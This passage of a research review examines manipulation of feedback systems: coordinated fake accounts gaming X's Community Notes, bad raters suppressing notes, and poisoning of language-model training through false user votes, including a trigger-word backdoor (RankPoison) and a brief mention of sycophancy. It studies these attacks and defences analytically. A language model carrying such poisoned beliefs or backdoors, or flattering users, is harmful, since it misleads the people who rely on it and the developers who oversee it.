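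*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a coordinated group could fake this agreement. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so the group's accounts can build rating histories that make them appear to hold different opinions, then support the same note. In a simulation based on X's data, 100 such accounts covered most of the range of viewpoints found among real users.

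Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the threshold. Of the notes with below-median scores, 7.0% needed fewer than ten ratings from accounts with the viewpoints reached in the simulation, rising to 10.7% if the accounts could have any viewpoint found among real users. No note that the system already classed as "not helpful" could cross the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Ten accounts would cost about $30, mainly for the phone numbers needed to register them.

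They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. In effect, the algorithm plots a note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line to them. The note's score is the height of the line at the centre of the viewpoint range, and a low rating at one end can tilt the line and raise it at the centre.

The simulation didn't include all of X's defences, such as its checks for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes. Other users might also vote a bad note down once it appears. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which gave them unusual knowledge of the system but also a stake in the conclusions.

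X has since added a defence that resembles the random assignment in Gilbert and colleagues' protocol. It recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested from contributors, and doesn't show the note if this score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample.

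False ratings can also keep good notes hidden. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters, called "bad", voted against notes they considered helpful enough to publish.

When about 12% of raters always did this, even without coordinating, every published note was unhelpful. When bad raters targeted only notes with one political slant, suppressing all the helpful ones took about 20% of raters and left other notes unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

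Simulated notes averaged 92 ratings, so 12% of raters means about 11 false ratings per note. Even without any bad raters, the algorithm left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished under favourable conditions.

X has a "helpfulness filter" (unrelated to Christiano's filters) that removes raters whose ratings of notes match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, it removed most bad raters when there were few of them. When more than about 12% of raters were bad, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

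*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how well their ratings reflect the quality of notes after accounting for political slant. On 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current one to reach the same accuracy on widely seen notes. When simulated attacks were added to real data, the scores of targeted notes also moved much less. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee a limit on the damage from an attack designed with this method in mind.

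Commercial recommenders are harder to study because most companies don't publish their code or data. Attacks on them usually use fake profiles to promote or demote particular products. Yan and Van Roy describe how Amazon's system recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed an evangelist's spiritual guide. Selvam and colleagues note that more recent attacks target systems that learn from behaviour such as clicks rather than from explicit ratings.

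### False feedback in language-model training

Developers often train language models further on users' votes, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that makes liked responses more probable and disliked ones less probable. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could teach a model falsehoods using only prompts and votes. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and votes for that statement whenever it appears.

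The experiments used small open models with about seven billion parameters. The table gives the main results for KTO, a training method that learns from individual positive and negative votes.

| False votes in the training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,000 | Choosing a false description of an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% |
| 200 of 2,000 | Choosing false financial news | 34% | 81% |
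| 100, plus 10,000 ordinary votes | Choosing false financial news | 34% | 73% |
| 200 of 2,000 | Writing insecure code in open-ended tasks | not given | 60% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | Repeating false facts in open-ended answers | not given | 16% |

General knowledge scores hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check might not reveal the attack.

The results for financial news show that the number of false votes matters more than their proportion. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because most ordinary feedback is about other topics. A vote on a recipe, for example, does nothing to correct a false claim about share prices.

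The threat is less severe than the multiple-choice results suggest, because at 200 false votes the model picked the false facts from two options but didn't repeat them when asked an open question. With DPO, another common training method, the false answers appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. This effect is clearly much smaller than the one with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They couldn't test the safeguards that commercial providers may use.

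Earlier studies assumed attackers with more control over the training data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two of these studies. In RankPoison, a dishonest annotator reversed preference labels so that the model wrote unusually long responses whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. In PoisonBench, the effect of false preference data had a log-linear relationship with its amount, so even small amounts mattered.

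The bandit theory doesn't apply directly to training on preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such data affects a model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards affect a bandit learner.

### How well real systems fit the theory

Christiano's guarantees require a separate decision for each named user, but Community Notes makes one decision about each note for everyone. Suppose all raters are honest, half want a note shown and half want it hidden, and each rater loses 1 if the decision goes against them. Whichever X chooses, the two halves' average losses add up to 1 per note, so at least one half has an average regret of at least 1/2, and low regret can't be guaranteed for every group.

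X could decide separately for each reader whether to show a correction, but people who dislike being corrected would then see fewer of them. These readers would have low regret by their own reports, but this would defeat the purpose of fact-checking.

A language model can respond differently to different users, but its developers usually train one set of parameters on everyone's feedback. They could keep ten candidate models, treat each as an expert, and use Christiano's filters to learn which model suits each user. For 100 million users, this would require storing only a billion numbers. But it would protect users from a false claim only if at least one candidate had not learned that claim.

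The semidefinite algorithm for collaborative filtering would be far too slow for Community Notes. By June 2025, X's public data contained about 1.15 million raters and 1.87 million notes. At the computing speed assumed earlier, the algorithm would take about 87 years to process one rating. Selvam and colleagues, by contrast, ran all their experiments with matrix factorisation on one large computer in at most 100 hours.

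Community Notes accounts persist, as the theory assumes, but they are easy to get, and an honest-looking record can make an account's support for a bad note more convincing. Under Christiano's guarantee, liars gain no advantage from such a record.

The theory also assumes that honest reports reflect what is good for the user. Community Notes gives raters a reason to report something else. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a note that scores below −0.05 can count against the raters who called it helpful. Raters who want to keep their standing may therefore vote for the result they expect. Resnick and Sami's system avoids this conflict because raters gain the most influence by predicting as accurately as possible.

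People may also give answers that don't reflect any settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings used to train language models. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful. It also changed average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they don't simply cancel out. A learner could therefore have low regret on these reports and still serve its users badly.

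Even consistent votes can reward the wrong behaviour. Hillel and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, as a known risk of learning from user feedback.

### Guarantees in systems that people use

No large service is known to run an algorithm with a regret guarantee for its honest users. Companies such as Amazon and Netflix keep most details of their recommenders private, so outsiders can't rule out that they do. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm, which relies on several safeguards, none of which has such a guarantee.

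The closest example is Tournesol, a small public platform where volunteers compare online videos. *Tournesol* (2022) describes the task as turning data from any number of accounts into scores for a set of alternatives. *Solidago* (2022) describes the platform's scoring system, which starts with a group of trusted users and extends trust to others through vouching. The system then limits how much each participant can change the scores, a property called Lipschitz resilience. Earlier methods of spreading trust through a network, such as EigenTrust, did not guarantee such a limit.

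This guarantee limits each account's influence but doesn't bound the losses of honest users. If each account can move a video's score by at most 0.01, 50 liars can move it by up to 0.5, and they can do the same to the next video. Unlike an algorithm with a regret guarantee for honest users, the system doesn't have to learn from the poor recommendations that follow.
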